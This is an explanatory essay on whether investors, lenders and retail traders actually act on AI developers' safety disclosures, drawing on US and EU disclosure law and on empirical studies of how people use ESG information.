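# Do investors and lenders act on AI safety disclosures, or only say they matter?

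## What counts as acting on a safety disclosure

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety disclosure is a document they publish about the dangers of their systems and the measures they take against them. It is a type of non-financial disclosure, which is published information about a company's conduct, risks or effects outside its accounts. Many proposals for governing AI assume that safety disclosures will influence the people who finance its development. An investor who learns that a developer tests its models carelessly might sell the shares, decline to fund the company or vote against its directors, and a bank might charge it more for a loan.

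Stated importance is how much weight a person says they give a kind of information in their decisions. Revealed use is a change in holdings, price, loan terms or votes that can be traced to that information. Researchers have compared the two at length for environmental, social and governance (ESG) information. There is much less evidence on AI safety disclosures, and a finding about sustainability reports can only suggest what may hold for AI.

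### What developers publish

A safety framework sets out which capabilities a developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. They cover written commitments, which may differ from practice. The larger problem for investors is that the commitments are so vague that they can hardly predict what a company will do, or check afterwards whether it kept its word. Most frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" to major decisions like pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will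 accept.

A system card accompanies a model's release and reports the developer's tests, the risks found and the safeguards added. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that the cards vary widely in how they describe the work of outside testers, often omitting the methods and sometimes the testers' names. Incident reports cover particular failures, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. Neither is written mainly for investors. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* separates investor reporting from both because they serve different audiences.

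Risk factors, the warnings that securities law requires in a prospectus or annual report, are written for investors. Anthropic's prospectus for its 2026 share offering includes them. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports, mostly in boilerplate. The same team collected 7,856 AI-related filings on Form 8-K, which US companies use to announce significant events within four business days. Of the filings whose tone a language model could classify, it rated about two thirds as positive. The filings rarely mentioned safety.

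A company's duty to disclose information to investors depends on materiality. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *TSC v. Northway*, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, *Basic v. Levinson* also requires weighing probability against magnitude, so a remote chance of an enormous loss can be material. But magnitude here means the loss to the investment, so harm to other people counts only if it hurts the company through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Because the test concerns a hypothetical reasonable investor, a fact can be material even if no actual investor has traded on it.

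### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every covered developer must publish a transparency report and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The larger developers must also publish a safety framework and, every three months, send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

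New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same thresholds, but shortens the ordinary deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, large developers must follow the framework they publish, and must publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. The last requirement addresses a complaint by Stelling and colleagues, who found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

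Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements resemble those of the other two states, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that SB 315 adds a requirement for independent audits of safety compliance. Two California laws from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate who may audit AI systems, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that they do not require developers to be audited.

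The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A provider can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, the main consequence of signing is that the provider must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

Congress could still override the state laws, though no federal statute does so now. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would stop states from adding requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its co-author Lori Trahan outlined a version that would preserve more protective state laws, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the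 full text.

These laws produce more information than financial pressure. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. An investor who ignored the fines would lose little. Some of the information may never reach investors, since California's incident reports go to a state office and the European code directs frameworks to a regulator.

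### Three proposals that rely on investors

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, propose that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence should work alongside regulation. Standardised disclosure would feed all four. They expect companies that reduce risk to attract capital and secure better terms, and competitors to copy them. Their model of an investor's valuation is

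RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value of an investment, E(X) its expected return, σ(X) the variability of that return and λ the investor's aversion to risk. Take an invented case with an expected return of 100, variability of 40 and λ of 0.5. The investment is worth 80. If a system card persuades the investor that variability is only 30, the value rises to 85, and the developer has gained from its disclosure.

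The model does not guarantee that result. Tomei and colleagues let risk aversion depend on I, the gap between what the company knows and what the investor knows:

λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I)

Here λ₀ is risk aversion under full transparency, and s can be positive or negative. Suppose disclosure closes the gap from 1 to 0 in the invented case. If s is 0.5, investors had been too cautious without the information, and the value rises from about 67 to 80. If s is −0.5, they had been too bold, and the value falls from about 88 to 80. Capital is better allocated in both cases, but in the second the fall in value gives the developer a reason not to disclose. Expected return here means private return, so the model excludes harm to others unless the investor deliberately adds it.

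Their example of due diligence at work is BP after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The company lost $105 billion, or 55%, of its market value, and investors pressed it to disclose its liabilities more fully. But investors were reacting to a disaster whose costs fell on BP itself. This is weak evidence that they would have acted on a safety document beforehand, as they would need to for the proposal to work.

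Strauss and colleagues want the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to issue guidance on which AI risks are material, add a dedicated item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, and require a standing AI section in annual reports. They would also reverse changes made in 2012 that let large companies raise money privately without public reporting. They assume that markets will then reward sound AI governance with lower capital costs and punish poor risk management. As precedent, they cite the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents, after which companies reported incidents faster and appeared to devote more resources to the problem. This is evidence about companies, which also faced SEC enforcement, and it doesn't show whether any investor acted on the disclosures.

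Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check AI developers' safety claims. At present, a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost, and investors cannot tell them apart. They argue that audits would let investors distinguish the two and would give insurers the data they need to offer coverage, which would lower the cost of capital. They assume investors would act on safety information they could trust. But they doubt that market discipline is enough in an industry where profits may be years away, and they say it is uncertain how much demand for audits will come from investors. They therefore recommend that governments require audits when buying AI services in high-stakes fields.

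### From rating to acting

All three proposals depend on a sequence of events. An investor or lender considers safety information important and reads it. The information changes an assumption in a valuation or credit assessment, such as the likely cost of lawsuits or the chance that a regulator delays a product. The new assumption leads to a different holding, price, loan term or vote. Finally, the company notices and changes its conduct.

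The sequence can stop at any step. An analyst may read a system card closely and conclude that it changes no forecast. A fund may sell its shares at the same price to a buyer who cares less, which doesn't affect the company because it receives no money when existing shares change hands. A lower share price does affect the company when it next issues shares or pays staff in them. In private funding, an investor's refusal matters only if others also refuse or ask for better terms. Lenders have more direct influence because they can write a covenant into the loan contract. This is a promise by the borrower, and breaking it gives the lender rights such as early repayment.

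### Five kinds of test

Surveys mostly measure the start of this sequence. They can reveal reasons that trading records don't contain, such as a manager finding the reports unreadable. But respondents give up nothing by rating a topic as important and can rate every topic that way, and people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it.

In a choice experiment with real money, participants gain or lose money depending on which investments they choose. A researcher might offer two funds with different safety criteria and raise the fee on one until people switch to the other. The fee at which they switch measures how much they will pay for their preference. By randomly assigning who receives the safety information, researchers can also test whether it changed people's choices. The experiment cannot establish whether the same people would have found the information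 on their own, or whether professionals investing billions would make the same choices.

Records of holdings and loans show what people did outside the laboratory, but it is hard to establish why they did it. A fund may hold few oil shares because its managers dislike pollution or because they prefer technology companies. Researchers therefore look for a change after a disclosure and compare it with any change among similar investors or borrowers the disclosure did not affect. For loans, they also need to measure the size of the effect. Banks quote interest margins in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, and ten basis points on a $1 billion loan is $1 million a year.

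An event study examines share prices around a piece of news. The researcher estimates how a share normally moves with the market and subtracts that from its actual return:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

where a and b come from an earlier, quiet period. If a share with a of zero and b of 1.5 falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −1.5%. The method needs a listed company, a clear date and news that nobody expected. System cards suit it badly, because they appear together with the model, and the price reacts to the product as well as to its dangers. Nor can a price reflect what a company has kept hidden, as Strauss and colleagues point out.

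Tests for a risk premium look at average returns over years. A risk premium is the extra expected return that investors require for bearing a risk they cannot diversify away. If investors see AI as such a risk, shares that do badly when the danger grows should earn more on average. Such a test could detect a concern that is already reflected in prices and so causes no reaction on any single day. It requires many years of data, because a few lucky years can look like a premium. A premium could also exist even if no investor had read a safety framework, since investors learn about AI risk from the news too.

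### Why the answers and the money may differ

If investors rate safety disclosures highly but the records show no change in what they buy, they may still have been sincere. The information may have been known already, in which case prices should have moved when it first came out. It may be too vague to use, as the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored often are, in which case more precise disclosures should get more use. Or the possible loss may be small compared with a developer's growth prospects, in which case investors should act only when the possible loss is large.

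An investor may have no mandate to act on a disclosure. An index fund must hold the companies in its index whatever their system cards report, though it can still vote its shares. A lender may have to wait until a loan comes up for renewal. In these cases, researchers can look at the decisions that the investor or lender is free to make.

Respondents may also give the answer they think the researcher or their employer wants to hear, in which case anonymous surveys should produce lower ratings. Fund companies have a commercial reason to express concern, because some clients pay for funds that do. Both explanations could apply to evidence that Tomei and colleagues cite in support of their proposal, that 1,395 investors, who manage $59 trillion, have endorsed the UN Principles for Responsible Investment and so committed themselves to consider non-financial disclosures. Those pledges concern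 responsible investment in general rather than AI safety, and a fund can show its pledge to clients. Finding out whether signatories invest differently from other investors would require comparing their portfolios.

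## Fund managers and sustainability information

Signatories of the UN Principles for Responsible Investment pay a low annual fee and publish a yearly report, and the organisation that runs the scheme did not remove anyone for missing its minimum standards until 2020. By March 2024 the scheme had 4,827 signatories managing $128 trillion (Edmans, Gosling and Jenter, *Sustainable Investing in Practice*, 2026). *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared the shareholdings of 684 signatories with those of other institutions between 2003 and 2017. Its evidence concerns sustainability ratings, so it applies to AI safety reports only by analogy.

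### What signatories hold

Three agencies supplied the ESG ratings. Gibson Brandon and colleagues put the ratings on a common scale, on which zero is the average company, and took the mean for each company. They then scored each portfolio:

portfolio score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here w is the fraction of the portfolio held in a company and s is that company's rating. A hypothetical fund with 60% of its money in a company rated 0.5 and 40% in one rated −0.25 scores 0.2.

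Outside the US, signatories scored about 13% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) higher than comparable non-signatories, and their scores rose by about 14% of a standard deviation after they signed. The advantage over non-signatories is real but small. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would move a portfolio from the middle of the ranking to about the 55th percentile. In the US, signatories scored no higher than other institutions, and their scores did not improve after they signed.

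Signatories also report how much of their shareholdings they manage with ESG criteria. US signatories that claimed to apply the criteria to all their shareholdings had ordinary scores, although they held less in alcohol, tobacco, gambling, oil and gas. US signatories that reported no use of ESG criteria, or gave no figures, scored 0.26 standard deviations below US institutions that had never signed.

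The US results don't seem to come from responsible investors deliberately buying poorly rated companies to press them to improve. Fewer US signatories reported such engagement (78%, against 89% elsewhere), and the portfolios of those that did scored no better over the next three years.

US institutions that signed the pledge attracted more new money than comparable non-signatories, and the largest inflows went to the group of signatories that reported no use of ESG criteria. Clients apparently could not tell the committed signatories from the rest. US institutions were also more likely to sign after a period of poor returns. Neither pattern appeared outside the US. The US results are good evidence that some institutions signed to win clients and did not change their portfolios.

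However, portfolio ratings are an imperfect measure of what managers read. Some fund managers interviewed by Edmans and colleagues complained that a company's rating depends on how much effort it puts into the agencies' questionnaires, and said they relied on their own analysis instead. A manager who studies sustainability reports closely but disagrees with the agencies could therefore have a portfolio with a low rating.

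### What investors say they use

For the best-known survey on the subject, *Why and How Investors Use ESG Information* (2017), Amel-Zadeh and Serafeim emailed senior investment professionals at 4,523 institutions in early 2016 and received 652 replies (a 14.4% response rate). Many people skipped questions, so the average question drew answers from about 9% of those contacted. Most respondents were mainstream investors. Only 8% were ESG specialists, and almost 70% of the institutions had less than a tenth of their assets in ESG investments.

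Of those who answered, 82% said they consider ESG information when making investment decisions. The most common reason, given by 63% of that group, was that the information is financially material to investment performance. About a third cited client demand, and about a third an ethical responsibility. Roughly half of all respondents (63% of 82%) therefore gave the financial reason. Amel-Zadeh and Serafeim overstate this share in their introduction by attributing the financial motive to the full 82%.

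The respondents' institutions managed $31 trillion, about 43% of the world's institutional assets at the time, but one employee's answer is weak evidence of how colleagues invest the rest of a large firm's money. Because the response rate was low, the true share would be about 7% instead of 82% if nobody who ignored the question considers ESG information. It is unlikely to be that low, but Amel-Zadeh and Serafeim warn that people who are more aware of ESG were probably more likely to reply.

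"Consider" is also a vague word. In the survey, 39% of respondents said they use ESG information to screen companies, which usually means excluding some of them, and 37% said they use it in discussions with companies. Only 34% of this fairly sympathetic group said they put it into their valuation models. A disclosure normally has to enter such a model to change what an investor will pay for a share.

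The obstacles they named help to explain why. The most common were that companies' information is not comparable (45%) and that there are no reporting standards (43%), followed by the cost of gathering and analysing the information (41%), its lack of detail (39%) and the difficulty of quantifying it (38%). Fewer said that reports were too infrequent (28%) or unreliable (26%), and just 1.4% said that their clients' mandates legally prevented them from using the information. Although 61% thought that building ESG information fully into valuations improves returns, respondents ranked this strategy only fourth in importance for the next five years. In interviews, investors blamed poor data and the industry's move towards index funds, which don't value companies individually.

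Vague safety frameworks and inconsistent system cards have defects similar to those of sustainability information. If poor data quality limited investors' use of that information in 2016, it should limit readers' use of these documents at least as much.

### Last of six

Edmans and colleagues surveyed a narrower group, managers of active share funds who make the investment decisions themselves. Between November 2023 and February 2024, they received answers from 509 managers, of whom 290 ran traditional funds and 219 ran funds that their firms market as sustainable. The response rate was between 8% and 12%. To attract sceptics as well as enthusiasts, the researchers stressed in the invitation that they were equally interested in funds that give sustainability little weight.

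The survey covered environmental and social performance, and left out governance because most investors already agree that it affects a company's value. Managers were asked to judge companies' actual effects on the world and to disregard marketing and disclosure. Their answers are therefore evidence about how much they care about conduct, which they might learn about from a company's report, the news or a factory visit.

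Managers ranked six influences on a company's long-term value, with 1 as the most important. Edmans and colleagues report average ranks of 1.67 for strategy and competitive position, 2.36 for operational performance, 3.71 for governance, 4.12 for corporate culture and 4.13 for capital structure (the mix of debt and shares that finances the company). Environmental and social performance came last at 5.01, and 73% of managers put it fifth or sixth. It came last even among managers of sustainable funds, one of whom wrote that a high ESG score "will not rescue a poor business model".

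Managers can rank the subject low and still think it is relevant. When they rated eight environmental and social issues separately, 85% called at least one financially material. The share was highest for employee well-being, at 59%, and lowest for demographic diversity, at 25%. Managers also worried more about bad performance than they valued good performance. Among traditional managers, 61% expected companies with poor records to earn lower risk-adjusted returns, while 45% expected companies with good records to earn higher ones. Several said that companies can be hurt by falling below a minimum standard but gain little from exceeding it.

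### Acting on other people's priorities

Despite the ranking, these managers' answers about what they do suggest that they consider environmental and social performance when they invest. Edmans and colleagues report those answers separately for the two kinds of fund.

| Share of managers who | Traditional funds | Sustainable funds |
|---|---|---|
| often use environmental and social performance to choose shares | 66% | 91% |
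| often do so for financial reasons | 51% | 74% |
| have engaged with a company to improve it | 64% | 92% |
| have acted differently because of mandates, policies or client wishes | 62% | 85% |
| would tolerate any loss of return for it | 24% | 30% |

Across both groups, 72% of managers said that an outside constraint had changed how they chose shares, voted or engaged with companies. An earlier draft gave 71%, which Enterprise Engagement Alliance's *Research* quotes. The constraints included the fund's mandate, firm-wide policies, clients' wishes, and concern for the fund's reputation or sustainability rating. The mandate mattered most for sustainable funds. Managers of traditional funds more often named firm policies and client wishes, each cited by 32%.

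The most common result was that managers avoided shares they expected to do well. About 30% of traditional managers and 50% of sustainable ones had done so. One manager had to sell his shares in an air-conditioning company because it earned a tiny part of its revenue from supplying white phosphorus to its country's defence ministry. His firm bars all its funds from owning shares in any company that makes white phosphorus, since no return would make up for the damage to the firm's reputation if the weapon killed children. He sold without expecting the phosphorus to hurt the company's profits.

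The managers said that sustainability mattered less than everything else on the list, but they traded on it because a client or employer required them to. A survey that asks managers only for their own opinions could therefore understate how much the information affects their portfolios. The 72% is the share of managers who said constraints had ever changed what they did. It includes any manager who avoided a single stock once, and it doesn't measure how much money moved.

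Constraints can also be counterproductive. A third of sustainable managers had avoided companies with poor records that they believed they could have improved. About a fifth of both groups said constraints had led them to focus on visible aspects of performance over more important ones.

### How much return they will give up

Edmans and colleagues also asked managers how much long-term return they would let a company sacrifice to improve its environmental and social performance. Only 27% would accept a loss of one basis point or more a year. Another 33% would accept none, and 40% said no sacrifice was necessary because there was no trade-off. That last group avoided the question, but their comments suggest that most would refuse a real loss. Just 2% of traditional managers and 5% of sustainable ones chose the highest option, 50 basis points or more.

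The researchers made the wording lenient by asking what managers would *tolerate*. In a trial version, they asked how much return managers themselves would sacrifice, and every tester answered zero. Many cited their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in their clients' interests.

Yet between 30% and 55% of managers had lost some return to constraints, depending on how one counts those who said the effect was impossible to quantify. Some managers who would not give up a basis point by choice had presumably given up more under a rule. This is consistent because a client who chooses a fund that excludes oil companies has accepted the cost, and the manager is following the client's instructions. A manager who excludes oil companies without being told to is spending someone else's money on a personal preference.

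If legal risk is part of what holds managers back, clarifying the law should change their portfolios. Gibson Brandon and colleagues tested this in the UK, where the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, clarified in 2013 that investors could consider ESG factors without breaching their fiduciary duties. Around that time, UK signatories of the principles improved their portfolio scores relative to UK non-signatories. US signatories have had no such certainty, because the Department of Labor's guidance to pension funds has changed with the party in power. One event in one country is limited evidence, but it suggests that some institutions had wanted to act on ESG factors and held back for fear of breaching their duties.

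### The "say-do" gap

The accounting firm EY surveyed 350 investment decision-makers and found what it calls a "say-do" gap. *How can investors balance short-term demands with long-term sustainability?* (EY, 2024) reports that 88% said their institutions had increased their use of ESG information over the past year. But 92% agreed that the risks many ESG investments and initiatives pose to near-term performance outweigh their later benefits, and 66% thought their institutions were likely to consider ESG factors less in future.

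The first two answers are compatible, because an investor can read more ESG information and use it to reject more projects. The statement also refers only to "many" investments, so respondents could agree with it and still think others are worth making. Of those surveyed, 57% agreed only "somewhat", and 35% agreed strongly. EY (2025) made a stronger claim in its press release, that 92% think the possible long-term gains from ESG investments do not justify giving up short-term performance, although the survey had no question about this.

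In EY's 2022 survey, 78% of investors said that companies should make ESG investments relevant to their business even if these reduced short-term profits. Opinion turned against ESG investing between the two surveys, but the shift from 78% on one side to 92% on the other seems to come more from the different wording of the questions.

EY's evidence on voting is better because it includes a record of behaviour. Of the investors surveyed, 86% said they had generally voted for shareholder resolutions on ESG matters. But average support for shareholder resolutions fell from 28.3% in 2023 to 21.6% in 2024, according to the organisation behind the UN principles. The 350 respondents may have been unusually supportive, and EY did not match their answers to their own votes, so the figures cannot show that any particular investor exaggerated. Still, the difference is large enough to make it hard to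 believe that 86% of investors in general usually vote for such resolutions.

EY sells auditing and advice on sustainability reporting, so it benefits if companies conclude that their reports are inadequate. This is a reason for caution about its finding that 80% of investors want more comparable and material reporting, but the finding agrees with what Amel-Zadeh and Serafeim, who had no such services to sell, found eight years earlier. New standards had not yet solved the problem. Fenwick's *EY Survey Reveals Emerging 'Say-Do' Gap between Sustainability Reporting and Investing* (2024) reports that only 29% of the investors surveyed thought the EU's reporting standards were detailed and complete enough for investment decisions, and 22% thought so of the main international standards.

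### Non-use and limited use

The clearest case of managers not using ESG information is the group of US signatories that reported no use of ESG criteria, held worse-rated portfolios than non-signatories and still gained clients. In Amel-Zadeh and Serafeim's survey, 18% of respondents said they do not consider ESG information at all, and in the later survey about a third of traditional managers said they do not often use it to choose shares.

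For many of the others, whether they use sustainability information depends on what they believe about returns. Edmans and colleagues found that 75% of managers who expected companies with good environmental and social records to outperform often used those records to choose shares for financial reasons, compared with 41% of managers without that belief. The gap between managers of sustainable and traditional funds was smaller, at 23 percentage points. These results are consistent with managers treating the information like any other input and acting on it when they expect it to improve returns.

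Managers may also read the information, decide that nothing needs to change, and so not press companies to do more. On each of the eight issues, the most common view was that companies already invest about the right amount for their shareholders. More managers saw overinvestment somewhere (68%) than saw underinvestment somewhere (51%).

Only 13% of the fund managers often favoured or avoided shares in order to affect a company's cost of capital, and those interviewed thought their trades had very little effect on prices. The proposals for governing AI through investors don't require this intention, since prices can move when many managers act for financial reasons. But fund managers cannot be counted on to punish a careless developer for the public's sake when its carelessness costs shareholders nothing.

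None of these researchers asked about AI safety. If managers treat it as they treat sustainability, a manager could change a portfolio after concluding that a safety disclosure affects the company's expected returns, or because a client or employer has adopted a rule that depends on the disclosure. Such a rule needs a criterion that both sides can check. It is fairly easy to check whether a company makes tobacco or white phosphorus, but much harder to check whether its safety framework is good enough. A client who wanted to exclude careless AI developers would have to find a measure of carelessness that the manager would accept, and be willing to bear the cost of excluding them.

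## Retail investors and sustainability information

Retail investors are individuals who invest their own money. They have no mandate and no fiduciary duty to clients, so they can give up returns for a cause, which most fund managers feel they cannot do. If personal values affect investment decisions, the effect should be easiest to find among retail investors. Researchers have looked for it using sustainability information rather than AI safety disclosures.

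### Robinhood users and company news

Moss, Naughton and Wang (2021), in *The Irrelevance of ESG Disclosure to Retail Investors*, examined whether users of Robinhood, a commission-free US share-trading app, bought or sold shares after companies issued ESG news. Until August 2020 Robinhood published the number of its users who owned each share, and an independent website, Robintrack, copied the figures every hour. The study used these records from June 2018 to December 2019. By the end of that period, more than 10 million people had registered with Robinhood. Their median age was about 30, and half were first-time investors.

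The researchers collected 830 ESG press releases from 86 listed companies. CSRWire, a newswire for sustainability news, supplied 460, which were mostly about environmental and social matters. The other 370 came from RavenPack, a news database, and were mostly about governance, such as executive appointments, resignations or pay. Companies wrote the releases themselves, just as AI developers write their own system cards.

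For each company, Moss and colleagues sorted trading days into four types: days with an ESG press release, days with any other press release, days with an earnings announcement and days with no news. They then measured the change in the number of owners over the three days centred on each one. Robinhood was growing fast, and total positions on the platform more than doubled during the study, so they also calculated a version that removes this growth:

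adjusted change = actual change − (company's share of all positions × change in all positions)

Suppose a company accounts for 0.1% of all positions and the total rises by 50,000. That growth alone would give it 50 new owners. If it gains 60, the adjusted change is 10.

A count of owners doesn't change when someone adds to a holding or sells only part of it, or when one user sells and another buys. To capture some of that turnover, the researchers measured how much the count varied from hour to hour.

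| Type of day | Number of days | Response compared with a day without news | Approximate change in owners at a typical company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings announcement | 498 | +6.01 | +60 |
| Other press release | 2,594 | +0.76 | +8 |
| ESG press release | 798 | −0.07 | −1 |

The third column shows the change in owners divided by the logarithm of the company's assets (roughly 10 for a typical company in the sample). The last column multiplies by that logarithm to recover the change in owners. The average company had 4,147 owners on Robinhood, and earnings news raised that number by about 1.5%. ESG news had no detectable effect. The other measures, including hourly turnover, gave the same result, as did separate tests of environmental, social and governance releases.

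### Why the earnings response matters

The study found a large response to earnings, so the lack of a response to ESG news is more likely to be real. If Robinhood users never read company news, or if the hourly counts were too crude to register their trades, the study would have found no response to earnings either.

However, earnings are among the most important news a company publishes, so a method that detects the response to them could still miss a weaker response. The other press releases are a better comparison, because users responded to them only about an eighth as strongly as to earnings and the method still detected it. On the growth-adjusted measure, the estimated response to these releases was 0.86, while the 95% confidence interval for the response to ESG releases runs from −0.37 to 0.44. The response to ESG releases is therefore unlikely to be more than about half as large as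 the response to other releases, but the method could have missed a smaller one.

ESG releases might also contain less news than other releases. There is some evidence against this, because Moss and colleagues found no measurable difference in how share prices moved after the two kinds of release. But they did not compare either kind with days without news, so this test cannot show that ESG releases moved prices at all.

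They also examined 46 cases in which a company joined or climbed *Fortune* magazine's list of the 100 best companies to work for. The companies' shares returned about 0.8 percentage points more than those of comparison companies over three days, but the number of Robinhood users who owned them did not detectably change. The ownership result is weak evidence, because its margin of error includes a response larger than the average response to earnings. The published version, *The Irrelevance of Environmental, Social, and Governance Disclosure to Retail Investors* (2023), reports that users did not respond even to the most visible ESG disclosures or to those with the clearest economic meaning.

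Naughton told Financial Planning that people who trade in private "do what will make them the most money". This is his interpretation, since the records don't include people's motives. The study also did not test whether users buy sustainable funds or whether they care about companies' conduct, which they might learn about elsewhere.

Retail investors do react to some ESG news. In *Retail Investors and ESG News* (2024), Li, Watts and Zhu found significantly more retail trading in US shares around ESG events that attracted extensive media coverage. The investors traded mainly when the news mattered for the company's financial performance. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers report that their conclusions also hold for Robinhood users. The two studies are compatible if most company press releases attract little attention and have little effect on profits. Someone who ignores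 a company's announcement about recycling may still sell the shares after a widely reported chemical spill.

### Beliefs and accounts at Vanguard

*Four facts about ESG beliefs and investor portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2025) compares investors' opinions with their holdings. The asset manager Vanguard surveys a random sample of its US clients every two months, and the researchers linked the anonymous answers to the clients' accounts. They analysed the sixteen rounds between June 2021 and December 2023 that included questions on ESG. The ESG questions came at the end of a general survey about markets and the economy, so people who care about ESG had no special reason to take part.

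When asked for the most important reason to invest in ESG assets, 24% of respondents said it was the right thing to do, 22% said it would protect them against climate risk, and 6% cited higher expected returns. The remaining 48% saw no reason to invest. On average, respondents expected ESG investments to return 2.1 percentage points a year less than the stock market over ten years. Only 3.4% owned any ESG fund.

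People's stated reasons for investing in ESG predicted whether they owned an ESG fund. Among those who gave the ethical reason, 6.8% owned one, compared with 0.9% of those who saw no reason to invest in ESG. But about 93% of the ethically motivated group owned none. Among people who were highly concerned about climate change, 5.6% owned one.

Within the ethically motivated group, ownership of ESG funds varied widely with expected returns. It was 4% among those who expected ESG investments to trail the market by more than half a percentage point a year, and 11% among those who expected them to beat it by more than half a point. Even the 4% rate was higher than the rate among people who saw no reason to invest in ESG, but most people who gave an ethical reason did not act on it. The direction of cause is uncertain, because buying an ESG fund may make people more optimistic about its returns.

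Respondents may have been sincere even though few owned ESG funds. They were choosing the best argument for ESG investing, and someone can choose the ethical argument and still doubt that buying a fund does much good. Vanguard's range may also have limited them. Its clients mostly buy its own funds, and ESG funds make up about 0.4% of the assets in those, compared with 1.2% for all US funds. Respondents may also have owned ESG funds elsewhere. They were older and richer than most retail investors, with an average age of 63 and about $684,000 at Vanguard. The 3.4% is therefore a poor estimate for all retail investors, but the comparison between 4% and 11% is less affected because both groups had access to the same funds.

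### When an adviser chooses the fund

Many people buy the funds that a financial adviser recommends. In *Investing responsibly*, Brooks and Williams (2025) compared what advised clients in the UK said about sustainability in a questionnaire with the ESG ratings of the funds they bought. The clients answered the questionnaire while getting real advice, so they had more reason to answer carefully than people who fill in online surveys for a small fee.

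Clients with stronger preferences for sustainability held higher-rated funds on average, but the relationship was weaker than the researchers expected. Most clients who considered responsible investing very important held some funds with no ESG rating, and clients who considered it unimportant often held highly rated funds. Brooks and Williams suggest that advisers weigh sustainability against a client's other needs and tend to recommend a mix of conventional and responsible funds to everyone.

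An unrated fund may still be sustainable, so the mismatch could be smaller than it looks. Even so, an adviser's influence is another reason an investor's holdings may not reflect what the investor cares about.

### Morningstar's globes

The strongest evidence that ordinary investors respond to sustainability information comes from March 2016, when Morningstar, a company that rates investment funds, began giving roughly 20,000 funds between one and five globes for sustainability. Hartzmark and Sussman, in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (2019), compared the money entering and leaving US mutual funds before and after the ratings began. Funds with the lowest rating had net outflows of more than $12 billion, and those with the highest had net inflows of more than $24 billion.

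According to Mirova's *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, an asset manager's summary of the study, the globes repackaged ESG data that already existed. This makes their launch in March 2016 a useful natural experiment, because the funds did not suddenly become more or less sustainable, so the change in flows is probably a response to the rating itself. Hartzmark and Sussman also found that investors reacted only to the top and bottom categories and ignored the more detailed information behind the globes.

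The two flows are large, but together they come to less than half a percent of the about $8 trillion held by the US mutual funds in the study. They also include money from institutions as well as individuals. Some of the $24 billion may have come from people who expected higher returns. In the study's experiments, participants took a high sustainability rating as a sign of better future performance, although the study found no evidence that the highly rated funds did perform better.

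### When ratings disagree

Morningstar gave each fund a single globe rating, but investors often face several conflicting ratings. Janssen and Zhang (2025), in *Do retail investors care about ESG ratings?*, surveyed 2,025 German retail investors and ran a choice experiment with them. About two in three said they owned sustainable equity funds, but only 6% said they actively used ESG ratings in their portfolio decisions.

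These answers are compatible, because someone can buy a sustainable fund on an adviser's recommendation or because of its name. Unlike Giglio and colleagues, the researchers could not check claims of ownership against accounts. The reported share is far above the 3.4% at Vanguard, so some respondents may have been mistaken or exaggerating, or German investors may buy more of these funds. Use of the ratings was closely linked to how credible people found them and how much they knew about sustainable finance.

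The experiment's registered plan, *ESG Rating Divergence and Sustainable Investments* (2024), describes the task as dividing a hypothetical €1,000 between a conventional fund and a sustainable one. Participants saw the ratings without having to look for them. They put more into the sustainable fund when its average rating was higher, and less when the ratings disagreed.

Janssen and Zhang explain the second effect by treating disagreement as noise. If one agency rates a fund highly and another rates it poorly, an investor learns less from the average than if both had given the same middling score. A standard formula for learning from unreliable information shows how this works:

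new estimate = prior estimate + k × (average rating − prior estimate), where k = v / (v + n)

Here v is the investor's uncertainty before seeing the ratings and n is the noise in the ratings, both measured as variances. Suppose an investor expects a typical fund to score 50 out of 100 and sees an average rating of 80, with v at 100. If the agencies agree and n is 25, then k is 0.8 and the estimate rises to 74. If they disagree and n is 100, then k is 0.5 and the estimate rises only to 65. Disagreement can also protect a poorly rated fund, because investors give a bad average less weight too.

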